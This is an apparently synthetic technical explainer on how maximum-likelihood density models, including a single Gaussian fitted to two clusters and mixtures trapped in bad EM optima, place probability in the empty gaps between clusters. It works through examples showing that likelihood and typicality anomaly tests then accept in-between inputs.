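# Why learned density models fill the gaps between clusters of data, and why likelihood and typicality tests then miss anomalies

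## Density models, typical sets and the two tests built on them

A density model is a function q(x) that assigns a probability density to every possible input x, such as a photograph, a heart trace or a row of sensor readings. Engineers fit it to samples from an unknown true distribution p(x). Density models are commonly used to detect anomalies. If q(x) is low for a new input, the process behind the training data probably did not produce it, and a system that depends on ordinary data should stop or call a person. This works only if q is low wherever p is low, which is often not the case when the data fall into separate clusters. The true density is close to zero in the space between clusters (the in-between region), but fitted models regularly put probability there, and the standard tests then pass inputs from that region as normal.

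Density is probability per unit volume, so the probability of a small region is roughly its density times its volume. A density can therefore exceed 1, and a region with very high density can have almost no probability if it is small enough.

The simplest density model is a single Gaussian. A mixture model is a weighted sum of several simple densities called components, which are usually Gaussians. Neural networks give more flexible models, such as normalizing flows, which turn Gaussian noise into data through an invertible map. Nearly all of these models learn by maximizing the likelihood of the training data.

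### Maximum likelihood

Given training points x₁, …, x_N and adjustable parameters θ, maximum likelihood picks the θ that makes the average log-density of the training data as high as possible:

> maximize over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ log q(xᵢ; θ)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The rule has a second reading in terms of the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far q is from p:

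> D(p‖q) = E_p[log p(x) − log q(x)]

Here E_p is the average over draws from the true distribution. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Because log p(x) does not involve θ, minimizing D(p‖q) is equivalent to maximizing E_p[log q(x)], which the training average estimates. Laine and Tomlin (2020) point out in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* that people use the forward divergence because the unknown p drops out of the problem. The reverse divergence D(q‖p) averages over draws from the model, and computing it would require evaluating p at those draws, which is impossible because p is unknown. However, because the forward divergence averages over real data, it contains no direct penalty for density that q puts where no data occur.

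### The likelihood test

Neural networks can be hard to certify for routine industrial use because their outputs can be unreliable when inputs differ from the training data. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, proposed a quantitative measure of novelty to address this and tried it on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. The likelihood test that grew out of this line of work fits a density model q to normal data. It then sets a threshold c on log q(x) so that only a small share of normal inputs held out from training, say 1%, fall below it. A new input x is flagged if log q(x) < c.

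There is a theoretical argument for flagging low-density inputs as anomalies. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible score for separating anomalies from normal data is the ratio of their densities, p_anomaly(x)/p(x). We don't know p_anomaly, but if anomalies are spread uniformly, it is a constant, and ranking inputs from highest ratio to lowest is the same as ranking them from lowest p(x) to highest. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) builds on Bishop's version of this argument and shows that under the uniform assumption the density score is optimal at every false-alarm rate.

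The argument has two conditions. First, whether a density is "uniform" depends on the coordinates used for the data. Järve and colleagues give an example in which a simple monotone transformation of the axis reverses which of two points is denser. Second, and more important for clustered data, the theorem is about the true density p. A test that used p would rank the region between clusters as the most anomalous, but the theorem does not carry over to a model q that has filled in that region.

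The likelihood test is still in use. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) describes its premise, that normal data have higher likelihood than anomalies, as the usual assumption for flows. "OOD" is short for out-of-distribution, which describes inputs from a different source than the training data. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) includes the likelihood test among the benchmark methods for models that work on brain recordings.

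### Where samples fall: entropy and the typical set

Around 2018, several groups found that image models often assign higher density to images from other datasets than to their training images. A test that flags only low-density inputs cannot catch these images. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed that this happens because samples do not fall where the density is highest.

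Coin flips show the effect without calculus. A tutorial from the statistical software project Stan uses the example of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and is flipped 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with probability about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Any particular sequence with 80 heads is about 10¹² times less probable, but there are more than 10²⁰ such sequences and only one with 100 heads. As a result, 99.9999% of runs have between 59 and 97 heads, and the most probable sequence almost never occurs.

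Entropy makes this precise. For a continuous distribution it is the average negative log-density:

> h(p) = E_p[−log p(x)] = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

The typical set contains the points whose own negative log-density lies within a chosen distance ε of that average:

> | −log p(x) − h(p) | ≤ ε

For a batch of M independent points, the mean of their negative log-densities replaces −log p(x). If the points are drawn from p, this mean converges to h(p) as M grows, so almost every large batch is typical.

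Fradelizi, Madiman and Wang (2015), in *Optimal Concentration of Information Content for Log-Concave Densities*, note that a linear change of units shifts the negative log-density and the entropy by the same amount, so the difference between them does not change. A nonlinear change of coordinates can alter this difference, so typicality only partly avoids the problem that Järve and colleagues raise about density.

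The standard example is a Gaussian in d dimensions with mean zero and variance 1 in every coordinate. Its negative log-density is

> −log p(x) = (d/2) log 2π + |x|²/2

where |x| is the distance from the centre. The squared distance |x|² is a sum of d independent squared coordinates, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean d and variance 2d. Two things follow. Samples lie near radius √d, in a shell whose thickness hardly changes with dimension (the radius has a standard deviation of about 0.7). And since |x|² enters the negative log-density with a factor of one half, the negative log-density has a standard deviation of √(2d)/2 = √(d/2) nats around the entropy, (d/2)(1 + log 2π).

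The density is highest at the centre, where the negative log-density is (d/2) log 2π. This is d/2 nats, or √(d/2) standard deviations, below the entropy.

| Dimension d | Radius of the shell, √d | Standard deviation of the negative log-density (nats) | Distance of the centre from the entropy (nats) | The same distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 7.1 | 50 | 7.1 |
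| 3,072 | 55.4 | 39.2 | 1,536 | 39.2 |

The last row gives the dimension of a colour image with 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels. In 100 dimensions, the chance that a sample lands within half the usual radius is below 2 in 10¹⁴, by a Chernoff bound. This is because density falls with radius as exp(−r²/2) while the volume of a thin shell grows as r to the power d − 1, so their product peaks at √(d − 1). Nalisnick and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on an all-gray image, which has the highest density even though no sample looks like it.

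In two dimensions, however, the centre's negative log-density is only one standard deviation from the entropy, so the typical set includes the centre for any sensible ε. The difference between "dense" and "typical" arises in high dimensions, and low-dimensional pictures of typical sets tend not to show it.

### The typicality test

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition into a test of whether a batch of M inputs x̃₁, …, x̃_M came from the model. M can be 1. The statistic is

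> ε̂ = | (1/M) Σₘ −log q(x̃ₘ) − ĥ |

where ĥ is an estimate of the model's entropy. A large ε̂ in either direction counts against the batch, so the test also flags inputs that are too dense. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Compute ĥ once, before any test data arrive.
2. From normal data held out from training, draw K batches of M points with replacement (a bootstrap) and compute ε̂ for each of them.
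3. Take the α-quantile of these K values as the threshold.
4. Flag a new batch if its ε̂ is above the threshold.

The paper's experiments use K = 50 and α = 0.99, which puts the threshold at or near the largest deviation among 50 normal batches. Step 2 requires held-out data because an overfitted model assigns unusually high density to its own training points. Once the threshold is set, testing a batch takes M density evaluations and a sum.

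A neural density model has no formula for its entropy, so step 1 can estimate it by averaging −log q over either samples from the model or the training data. Statisticians call the second option the resubstitution estimator. The training data worked better overall, and model samples did better in only one of the paper's comparisons. With a flow trained on pictures of clothing, the training-data version flagged every batch of 25 images of letters, while the model-sample version flagged none. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this mostly to the wider spread of log-densities among the model's own samples.

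The two estimates also converge to different numbers. The average over model samples converges to h(q), the entropy of the model, while the average over training data converges to E_p[−log q(x)], which equals h(p) + D(p‖q). The paper treats the second average as an approximation to the model's entropy that should be good when N is large, but a large N does not by itself remove the difference between the two limits. The limits are equal if q = p but can differ otherwise, and "the typical set of the model" then means something slightly different depending on which data were used to compute ĥ.

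For a single input (M = 1), the typicality test is a likelihood test with a second cut-off. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, use a similar test as a baseline, flagging points whose likelihood is far above or below the median for normal data. The EEG benchmark scores each input by its distance from an entropy estimate taken from validation data. All these versions depend on the input only through log q(x), so they ignore where it lies. An anomaly between clusters therefore passes both the likelihood test and the typicality test if the model assigns it the log-density of an ordinary point.

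Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge a limit of this kind. Given large enough batches, their test will reject data from a wrong source unless that source's typical set lies inside the model's. The size of a typical set grows with entropy, and its log-volume is at most M(h(q) + ε). A model with higher entropy therefore accepts a larger volume of inputs, which leaves more room for another source's typical set to fall inside its own. They consider this limitation reasonable for a test that needs no description of the anomalies in advance. That trade-off is fair unless training itself tends to enlarge the typical set in the places where anomalies occur.

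Wang and colleagues construct an anomaly that always passes the typicality test. Suppose a transformation turns normal inputs into d independent standard Gaussian coordinates, so that the test amounts to checking that the mean squared coordinate is close to 1. An anomalous source draws the first two coordinates from a circle of radius √2 and copies that pair into all the remaining coordinates. The mean square is then always exactly 1, so every sample lies in the middle of the shell and passes, although its coordinates repeat in a way that no normal input's would.

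### When a typical set exists

The law of large numbers guarantees that the mean negative log-density of a large batch is close to the entropy, but there is no such general guarantee for a single input. The Gaussian shell result is proved for Gaussians, and *Dimensional behaviour of entropy and information* (2011) notes that in general there is no reason to expect the same concentration for other distributions. Wang and colleagues knew of proofs for only two classes: stationary ergodic processes (roughly, sequences whose long-run averages are the same in every run) and log-concave distributions (those whose log-density is concave). Bobkov and Madiman proved concentration for log-concave distributions in *Concentration of the information in data with log-concave distributions* (2010). Fradelizi and colleagues later gave the sharp bound for this class, showing that in d dimensions the variance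 of the negative log-density is at most d, compared with d/2 for the Gaussian.

*Concentration of information content for convex measures* (Fradelizi, Li and Madiman, 2015) extended the log-concave result to a wider family that allows much heavier tails, with weaker bounds. Neither theorem covers separate clusters. Both apply only to densities that never drop below the lower of the two end values along a straight line between two points, and the density between separate clusters does drop below it. A process that picks one of several clusters at the start and stays there is not ergodic, so results that require ergodicity do not cover it either.

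The typicality test can fail even with a perfect model. Take two equally likely Gaussian clusters, far apart in 100 dimensions, one with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate and the other with standard deviation 2. Their entropies differ by 100 log 2, or about 69 nats. The entropy of the whole distribution is about halfway between, so the negative log-likelihoods of samples from either cluster differ from it by about 35 nats on average, with a standard deviation of only 7. A narrow band around the entropy therefore contains almost no samples. If the bootstrap widens the band to include 99% of normal points, its half-width ε is about 51 nats. The centre of the wider cluster, where samples almost never fall, is only 15 nats from the entropy, so it passes the test.

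In that example, however, q equals p and the region between the clusters stays empty, whereas real models are trained imperfectly on finite data. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree on why likelihoods fail to detect anomalies. Some blame dense regions outside the typical set, and others blame errors in the model's density estimate. The typicality test addresses only the first problem. It uses the learned model to compute −log q, an entropy estimate and a threshold, and assumes the result describes the true distribution. Laine and Tomlin observed that the theory behind such tests usually assumes the density is known, and set out to study what happens when the typical set comes from a model that has learned the wrong distribution.

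## One Gaussian fitted to two clusters

The simplest case of a model that has learned the wrong distribution is a single Gaussian fitted to two clusters. Suppose the true distribution is an equal mixture of two Gaussians in d dimensions, with centres 12 units apart on the first axis:

> p(x) = ½ N(x; +6e₁, I) + ½ N(x; −6e₁, I)

Here e₁ is the unit vector along the first axis and I is the identity matrix, so each cluster has variance 1 in every direction. All figures for these two clusters are calculated from the formulas, assuming unlimited training data, not measured on a trained model.

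The maximum-likelihood Gaussian takes its mean and variance from p, as Zhang, Bird and colleagues (2019), in *Variational f-divergence Minimization*, write out for one dimension. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) gives the same moment-matching rule for Gaussian families in general. The mean here is zero by symmetry. Along the first axis every point is +6 or −6 plus unit noise, so the variance is 6² + 1 = 37. Along every other axis it is 1, and the axes are uncorrelated:

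> q(x) = N(x; 0, diag(37, 1, …, 1))

This Gaussian is densest at the midpoint between the clusters. Its density there is exp(36/74) ≈ 1.63 times its density at a cluster centre, whereas the true density at the midpoint is 2e⁻¹⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the true density at a centre. The probabilities along the first axis differ just as much:

| Position on the first axis | True probability | Model probability |
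|---|---|---|
| \|x₁\| below 1 | 0.00003% | 13% |
| \|x₁\| below 3 | 0.13% | 38% |
| \|x₁\| from 3 to 9 (around the clusters) | 99.7% | 48% |
| \|x₁\| above 9 | 0.13% | 14% |

More than half of the model's probability is over three standard deviations from both centres. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows the same behaviour in a plot of a round Gaussian fitted to a mixture. The maximum-likelihood fit avoids giving any data point an extremely small probability, but assigns a lot of probability to regions without data.

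No other single Gaussian can cover both clusters and leave the gap empty. Every Gaussian is log-concave, so its density at the midpoint is at least the lower of its densities at the two centres. Moving the clusters apart makes the fit worse. With centres at ±60, 66% of the model's probability lies in the gap, more than three cluster standard deviations from either centre, and this share approaches 68% as the distance grows. A mixture with two components could represent p exactly, but training can merge clusters even when a model has enough components.

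### Both tests accept a point in the gap

For a Gaussian with the same variance σ² on every axis, Nalisnick and colleagues show that a single point is typical if ½ |d − |x − μ|²/σ²| ≤ ε. When the variances differ, each squared coordinate has to be divided by its own variance. For the fitted Gaussian the condition becomes

> ½ | d − x₁²/37 − (x₂² + … + x_d²) | ≤ ε

A point with x₁ = 0 and unit noise on the other axes lies between the clusters. Its other d − 1 squared coordinates add up to d − 1 on average, so its negative log-density is on average half a nat below the model's entropy. Normal points scatter around that entropy by about √(d/2) nats, which is far more than half a nat when d is large. The typicality test therefore flags the in-between point about as often as it flags normal data. The likelihood test does no better, because the point's log-density is on average half a nat higher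 than that of normal data.

The engineer can estimate the entropy from either training data or model samples. The average of −log q over the training data depends on p only through its mean and variances, which the fit has matched, so the two estimates agree in the limit of infinite data even though q is badly wrong.

### Why maximum likelihood settles on this fit

The same matching of moments makes the cost easy to compute. The forward KL divergence is the model's entropy minus the true entropy, and the contributions of all axes but the first cancel:

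> D(p‖q) = h(q) − h(p) = ½ log 37 − log 2 ≈ 1.805 − 0.693 = 1.112 nats

The log 2 is the entropy of the choice between two equal clusters, whose overlap is negligible. The fitted Gaussian's average log-likelihood is 1.11 nats per sample lower than the true density's, in any dimension. This difference grows slowly with the distance between the clusters, and moving the centres from ±6 to ±60 raises it only to 3.40 nats.

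Covering only one cluster well gives a far lower likelihood than spanning both. A Gaussian N(6e₁, I) fits half the data perfectly, but the other half lie 12 standard deviations from its centre and lose 72 nats each on average. Overall, its log-likelihood falls short of the true density's by 35.3 nats per sample. Maximum likelihood penalizes a model heavily for giving real data a low density and only lightly for spreading probability over places where no data occur.

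How lightly becomes clear if we take a model that is right except that it puts a share m of its probability in the gap:

> q(x) = (1 − m) p(x) + m r(x)

where r is some density confined to the gap. At nearly every data point r is zero, so q is simply (1 − m) times p, and the loss is −log(1 − m) nats per sample. Wasting 10% of the probability costs 0.11 nats, and wasting half costs 0.69. For the 38% that the fitted Gaussian puts at |x₁| < 3, this comes to 0.48 nats. The other 0.64 nats of its cost come from the probability beyond the clusters and from the wrong shape within them.

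Theis and colleagues give a more extreme example, which they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. A model that mixes 1% of a good image model with 99% white noise will generate noise 99% of the time, yet its log-likelihood is at most log 100 ≈ 4.61 nats lower than that of the good model alone. They report that the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Nobody would notice the 1.11 nats of the two-cluster fit in an average likelihood score when differences are that large.

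Wasted probability does not always harm an anomaly test, however. Probability that a model places on white noise is spread over an enormous volume, so the density at any one point is far below that of a real image. A likelihood test uses density, so it could still flag the noise. The gap between two clusters has a much smaller volume, because it is a few units wide on one axis and no wider than the clusters on all the others. Probability placed there gives points a density close to that of normal data.

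### Reverse KL, and what else training can minimize

Unlike forward KL, reverse KL directly penalizes density in the gap. For two candidate Gaussians the costs are, again by worked arithmetic:

| Gaussian | Forward KL, D(p‖q) | Reverse KL, D(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 37 on the first axis | 1.11 nats | 5.76 nats |
| One cluster only, N(6e₁, I) | 35.3 nats | 0.69 nats |

The ranking flips. The value 0.69 is log 2, which agrees with a general result in *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation. If a model reproduces one component of a mixture whose components do not overlap, its reverse KL is −log of that component's weight. The missing components add nothing. In a similar example with one Gaussian and two modes, *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) finds that reverse KL has a local minimum at each mode when the modes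 are far enough apart.

Fitting by reverse KL does not fix anomaly detection. Suppose an engineer fits N(6e₁, I) this way and then sets the threshold on held-out normal data, as both tests require. Half of those data come from the missing cluster, where the log-density is about 72 nats lower than in the covered cluster. To keep false alarms at 1%, the engineer has to make the threshold loose enough to accept nearly all of them. A point midway between the clusters is only about 18 nats below the covered cluster, so it passes too. Reverse KL helps detect anomalies in the gap only if the model can represent all the clusters.

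A model trained with reverse KL can cover all the clusters if it is flexible enough. Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network on seven Gaussian clusters arranged in a circle, and the version trained with reverse KL covered all seven. For images of handwritten digits, they first trained the model with forward KL for 20 epochs (passes through the data) to keep it from collapsing onto a few modes.

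These experiments are also relevant to Laine and Tomlin's claim that forward KL is, "to the best of our knowledge", "the only divergence which can directly be optimized for". They argue that every other divergence requires knowing p, but several methods published before their paper avoid this requirement.

Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, use a second neural network. Their method covers the f-divergences, a family that includes both directions of KL. For reverse KL it rests on a lower bound that holds for any function T with negative values:

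> D(q‖p) ≥ 1 + E_p[T(x)] + E_q[log(−T(x))]

The right-hand side needs only averages over training data and over model samples. The bound is exact when T(x) = −q(x)/p(x). Training therefore adjusts T to raise the bound and the model to lower it, either alternately or in a single step. Nowozin and colleagues tested this by fitting one Gaussian to a one-dimensional mixture, where they could also compute the best fit numerically. The Gaussian learned from samples had mean 1.562, close to the reverse-KL optimum of 1.578 and far from the forward-KL optimum of 1.010, so the method had found the intended solution.

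Nowozin and colleagues designed the method for neural samplers, which produce samples but no computable likelihood. A density test, however, needs q(x) for each input, so this kind of training would have to be applied to a model with a computable density, such as a flow. In their survey of related work, Laine and Tomlin cite two papers on training density models adversarially.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the second density-ratio network by adding Gaussian noise to the training points and to the model's samples. The noisy training distribution is then a sum of Gaussians centred on the training points, so they can compute its density directly. Their method minimizes an upper bound on the reverse KL between the two noisy distributions.

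A third route needs neither added noise nor a second network. A scoring rule S(x, q) is a loss for quoting the density q when the outcome x occurs, and it is proper if quoting the true density minimizes the expected loss. Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014), in *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference*, explain that every proper scoring rule has its own divergence from p to q, and that averaging the score over the training data is enough to minimize it. Log-density gives forward KL. Another member of the family is the Tsallis score, with a parameter γ > 1:

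> S(x, q) = (γ − 1) ∫ q(y)^γ dy − γ q(x)^(γ−1)

The integral has a closed form for a Gaussian, so an engineer can optimize this score from samples as directly as a likelihood. Laine and Tomlin's claim is therefore wrong even on a strict reading of "directly".

*Proper local scoring rules* (2011) notes that, on the real line, the log score is the only proper scoring rule that uses the density solely at the observed outcome. This makes maximum likelihood convenient and explains why the loss has no separate term for density in a gap. Density in the gap affects the loss only because the total probability is 1, so any probability placed there is unavailable near the data points.

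Adding a term for density elsewhere does not guarantee a better fit. The integral in the Tsallis score covers the whole space, including the gap. But it raises q to the power γ, so thinly spread density adds little to it. For the two clusters at ±6 in one dimension, with γ = 2, the best single Gaussian is still centred on the gap. Its standard deviation is about 8.2, compared with 6.1 for the maximum-likelihood fit. Changing the objective can change which wrong model training selects, but the poor fit here comes from using a single Gaussian.

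### Why the true density can miss the same point

Suppose training succeeds completely, so that q = p. Even then, a typicality test in high dimensions often fails to flag points between the clusters, even though that region is nearly empty.

Take the same point as before, with x₁ = 0 and ordinary noise on the other axes. At x₁ = 0 it is six standard deviations from either centre, which adds 6²/2 = 18 nats to its negative log-density. Compared with an average normal point, it lacks the half nat that noise on the first axis would contribute. The true entropy also includes the log 2 for the choice of cluster, so on average the point lies

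> 18 − 0.5 − 0.693 ≈ 16.8 nats

above the entropy. This number is the same in every dimension. The spread of normal points is not. Fradelizi and colleagues call the variance of the negative log-density the varentropy. For these two clusters it is d/2, as for a single Gaussian, because both clusters have the same shape and weight. The band that contains about 95% of normal points is therefore ±1.96√(d/2) nats wide. At d = 100 that is ±13.9 nats, and the point usually falls outside. At d = 3,072 it is ±77 nats, and the point usually falls well inside.

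The deviation of 16.8 nats equals the half-width of the band at about d = 147. Above that dimension, the test misses more than half of such points, even with a perfect model. At d = 3,072 it flags 7% of them, compared with 5% of normal points. A one-sided likelihood test with the same false-alarm rate flags 11%. A test of x₁ alone would flag all of these points. Both standard tests add up the surprise from all 3,072 coordinates, so ordinary variation in the other 3,071 hides the anomaly in x₁.

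The typicality test rests on a theorem about large batches, which *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) restates. The theorem does not help here, because it limits false alarms but does not determine how often a single anomaly falls outside the typical set. Many applications need to test single points. *SCOPED* (2025), a detector built on diffusion models, applies typicality to individual inputs in high dimensions, with a threshold calibrated on normal data.

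A small error in the model makes the problem worse while barely raising the training loss. Let q equal p, except that one millionth of its probability has moved to a spurious third cluster, N(0, I), in the middle of the gap. The average training loss rises by one millionth of a nat. The in-between point is now 12.6 nats from the entropy instead of 16.8, so it now falls inside the ±13.9 band at d = 100.

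### What batches change

Testing several points together narrows the band. The average negative log-density of M independent points has a standard deviation of √(d/2)/√M, but the average deviation of in-between points does not change with M. The test catches a batch containing only in-between points about half the time once the band has narrowed to that deviation. The table gives figures for a 95% band calibrated on normal data.

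| Dimension d | Half-width of the band for one point, true density (nats) | Share of single in-between points flagged, true density | Batch caught half the time, true density | Batch caught half the time, fitted Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 100% | 1 | about 70 |
| 100 | 13.9 | 65% | 1 | about 760 |
| 1,000 | 43.8 | 12% | 7 | about 7,700 |
| 3,072 | 76.8 | 7% | 21 | about 23,600 |

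The required batch size grows in proportion to d under either density, but it is more than a thousand times larger under the fitted Gaussian. The deviation to detect is 16.8 nats under the true density but only half a nat under the fitted Gaussian. That half-nat deviation is toward *higher* density, so a likelihood test that flags only low densities would miss the batch at any size.

These batches are also the easiest to detect, because every point in them comes from the gap. If half the points are normal, the average deviation halves and the batch has to be four times as large. At d = 3,072, the batch then needs about 84 points under the true density and about 94,000 under the fitted Gaussian.

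## Three clusters, three components, and a fit that merges two of them

Even when a mixture has as many components as there are clusters, training may leave one component covering two clusters while another covers a cluster that already has its own component. The cause is the method used to maximize the likelihood. The log-density of a mixture is the logarithm of a sum, so the best centres have no closed-form solution, and the standard way to search for them is expectation-maximization (EM).

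EM is easiest to follow when M components have equal weights and variance 1, so that only their centres μ₁, …, μ_M are unknown. It starts from a guess and repeats two steps:

1. **E-step.** For each data point x, compute how much of it each component accounts for. This share is the component's responsibility, and a point's responsibilities add up to 1:

> wᵢ(x) = exp(−|x − μᵢ|²/2) / Σⱼ exp(−|x − μⱼ|²/2)

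2. **M-step.** Move each centre to the average of the data, weighted by its responsibilities:

> μᵢ = Σₓ wᵢ(x) x / Σₓ wᵢ(x)

If the weights and variances are free, the M-step also sets each component's weight to its average responsibility and its variance to the weighted variance of the data around its new centre. No round of EM lowers the likelihood.

### A run by hand

This example has three equally large clusters on a line, centred at −6, +6 and 100, each with variance 1. The three fitted centres start at −5, 99 and 101. The figures below are again calculated from the formulas, assuming unlimited data.

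A data point at +6 is 11 units from the first centre, so the first component fits it badly. But the next centre is 93 units away, and responsibility depends only on relative fit. The first component therefore gets all but about e^(−4,264) of the responsibility for the point. It gets essentially all the responsibility for both near clusters, so the M-step moves its centre from −5 to their average, 0, where it stays in the next round.

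The other two centres share the far cluster and move slowly toward each other. Each centre's distance from 100 falls from 1 to 0.61, then to 0.47, and is still about 0.07 after 100 rounds. The final fit has centres at 0, 100 and 100, with the component at 0 in the middle of the gap.

This fit is bad by the standard of the likelihood too. If the near clusters lie at ±R, its average log-likelihood is lower than the true density's by

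> R²/3 − (log 2)/3

which is 11.77 nats for R = 6. EM cannot collect this gain because every gradual route to it leads downhill first. To reach the near pair, one of the two centres at 100 would have to leave the far cluster. The remaining component has a fixed weight of one third, so the density there would halve. That costs log 2 on a third of the data, or 0.23 nats on average.

Free weights remove this barrier, since the remaining component can take over the weight of the one that leaves without lowering the likelihood. EM still does not move the spare component to the pair, because that component's responsibility for points there is practically zero.

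### Bad optima are common, and they have a pattern

In 2006 Nathan Srebro asked whether such traps disappear with infinite data. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that they do not. For any number of components M ≥ 3 and any constant C, there is a mixture of well-separated clusters whose likelihood has a local maximum (a fit that no small change improves) more than C nats below the likelihood of the true density. The proof for M = 3 uses the arrangement above, with clusters at −R, R and γR for a large γ, and the gap grows without limit as R grows.

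Three is the smallest number of clusters for which this happens. Later work proved that EM finds the best fit from random starts when there are two equally weighted clusters and two components.

Jin and colleagues also studied how often EM ends at a bad point from the usual random start, which draws the M initial centres from the data. They proved that for some well-separated mixtures this happens with probability at least 1 − exp(−cM), where c is a positive constant. The clusters in these mixtures form two distant groups, each group splits into two smaller groups a hundred times closer together, and so on down to single clusters. EM cannot move a centre from one group to another, so nearly every group must receive the right number of centres at the start. Working through the proof's recursion gives a chance of success for these mixtures of at most about 8% with 8 clusters and 0.12% with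 16.

Chen and Xi (2020), in *Likelihood Landscape and Local Minima Structures of Gaussian Mixture Models*, described what all the local optima look like. When the clusters are far enough apart, each optimum combines two patterns:

- several fitted centres lie on one true cluster, or
- one fitted centre lies near the mean of several true clusters.

In the paper's example, five components fit four clusters. One centre is halfway between clusters 1 and 2, three are on cluster 3, and the fifth is on cluster 4. The theorem also allows a component that accounts for almost no data, but not two components that sit between two clusters and jointly cover both. It holds whether the model has too few components, too many or the right number.

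This is the worst possible pattern for anomaly detection, because the mean of several separate clusters usually lies in empty space.

If the model has k components for k clusters and all distances between clusters are similar, the required separation is at least a constant times k⁷ standard deviations. For k = 3, that is 2,187 times an unspecified constant. Chen and Xi did not try to find the best power of k. For three equally spaced clusters on a line, they need only a sufficiently large constant separation. In that case, a merged centre can cover only neighbouring clusters, and its distance from their midpoint is exponentially small in the square of the separation.

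Both papers assume equal weights and a fixed, known variance. Jin and colleagues fix the variance partly because a component could otherwise centre on a single data point and shrink its variance towards zero, which would make the likelihood grow without limit.

Merging also occurs outside these assumptions. *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lets the weights vary and plots a run with five components and five clusters in which one centre stops between two clusters. *On Model-Based Clustering With Entropic Optimal Transport* (Mena, 2026) fits mixtures with one component per neuron and free component shapes to microscope images of the roundworm *C. elegans*. EM typically merged two nearby cells into one component.

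### What the two tests do with the merged component

With fixed variance, the model has a peak at 0, where there are no data, and the data at ±6 lie six standard deviations from that peak. A likelihood test that accepts those data must also accept every point between them.

The outcome of the typicality test depends on whether the entropy estimate comes from model samples or from training data. In this example, model samples fall near 0 and 100, where the model's density is high, and give an estimate of 2.06 nats. The training data include the points at ±6, where the model's density is tiny, and give 14.29 nats.

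The test batch has 25 points drawn from a unit Gaussian centred at 0, and the threshold accepts 99% of normal batches. The last column shows the same test when EM also fits the weights and variances.

| | Fixed variance, entropy from model samples | Fixed variance, entropy from training data | Free variance, either estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy estimate (nats) | 2.06 | 14.29 | 3.26 |
| Threshold on the deviation (nats) | 16.9 | 5.2 | 0.35 |
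| Deviation of the in-between batch (nats) | 0.46 | 11.8 | 0.12 |
| Result | accepted | flagged | accepted |

When the estimate comes from model samples, the anomalous in-between batch looks more typical than normal batches, which deviate from the estimate by 12.2 nats on average. The bootstrap calibration sets the threshold high enough to accept those normal batches, so the in-between batch passes at any size. When the estimate comes from training data, normal batches lie near it and the in-between batch stands out.

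However, the training-data estimate does not help with single points. A point at 0 deviates from it by 12.3 nats, and an average point of the far cluster deviates by 12.5 in the same direction, so any threshold that accepts the far cluster also accepts the point at 0.

Allowing the variance to change makes the error harder to detect. The merged component widens to variance 37 and takes two thirds of the weight, so it becomes the single Gaussian fitted to two clusters in the previous section. The average log-likelihood lost by merging the clusters falls from 11.77 nats to 0.74, and the two entropy estimates agree again. An engineer who compares the estimates would notice a problem with the fixed-variance fit but not with this one.

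### Choosing better starting points

The chance that M starting points drawn at random from M equally large clusters include one from each cluster is M!/M^M. This is 22% for 3 clusters, 3.8% for 5 and about 2 × 10⁻⁸ for 20. With 20 clusters, an engineer would need to draw about 43 million sets of starting points on average to get one that covers every cluster.

EM can correct some of the misses. *Overspecified Mixture Discriminant Analysis* (2025) cites a result by Segol and Nadler that EM on well-separated clusters converges even when centres start near the midpoint between two clusters. In the worked example, two centres that both start in the cluster at −6 will separate and cover the pair, as the two-cluster result suggests. Only starts with fewer than two centres in the pair fail, and they make up 7/27 (26%) of random starts. The formula therefore underestimates EM's success rate, although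 it shows how quickly random starts get worse as clusters are added.

A common improvement is the seeding rule k-means++. It draws the first centre at random from the data and each later one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. In the worked example this cuts the failure rate from 26% to about 1.3%.

The benefit can disappear in high dimensions. In d dimensions, the squared distance between two points in the same cluster averages 2d, and the distance of 12 between the near clusters adds only 144. If we add 99 noise coordinates to the example and the same kinds of start still fail, the failure rate of k-means++ returns to about 26%. In simulations with 2 to 20 dimensions, Mena found that seeds improved as the dimension grew. This is probably because the clusters in those simulations also moved apart, while here their distance stays fixed.

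Mena ran EM from five k-means++ starts on each of 200 simulated datasets per setting. The best of the five runs usually found the right solution with up to about 10 clusters, but with more clusters EM often got stuck in a poor local optimum. It is also common to start EM from the result of a full k-means run, but this carries a similar risk, because *Structures of Spurious Local Minima in k-means* (2020) finds the same two patterns in the local optima of k-means.

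Mena's remedy, Sinkhorn-EM, adjusts the responsibilities in the E-step so that each component's average share of the data equals its assigned weight. In the worked example, the component at 0 could then take only a third of the data instead of two thirds. The other two components must take two thirds between them, but the far cluster contains only one third. They have to take the rest from the pair, which pulls one of them across the gap.

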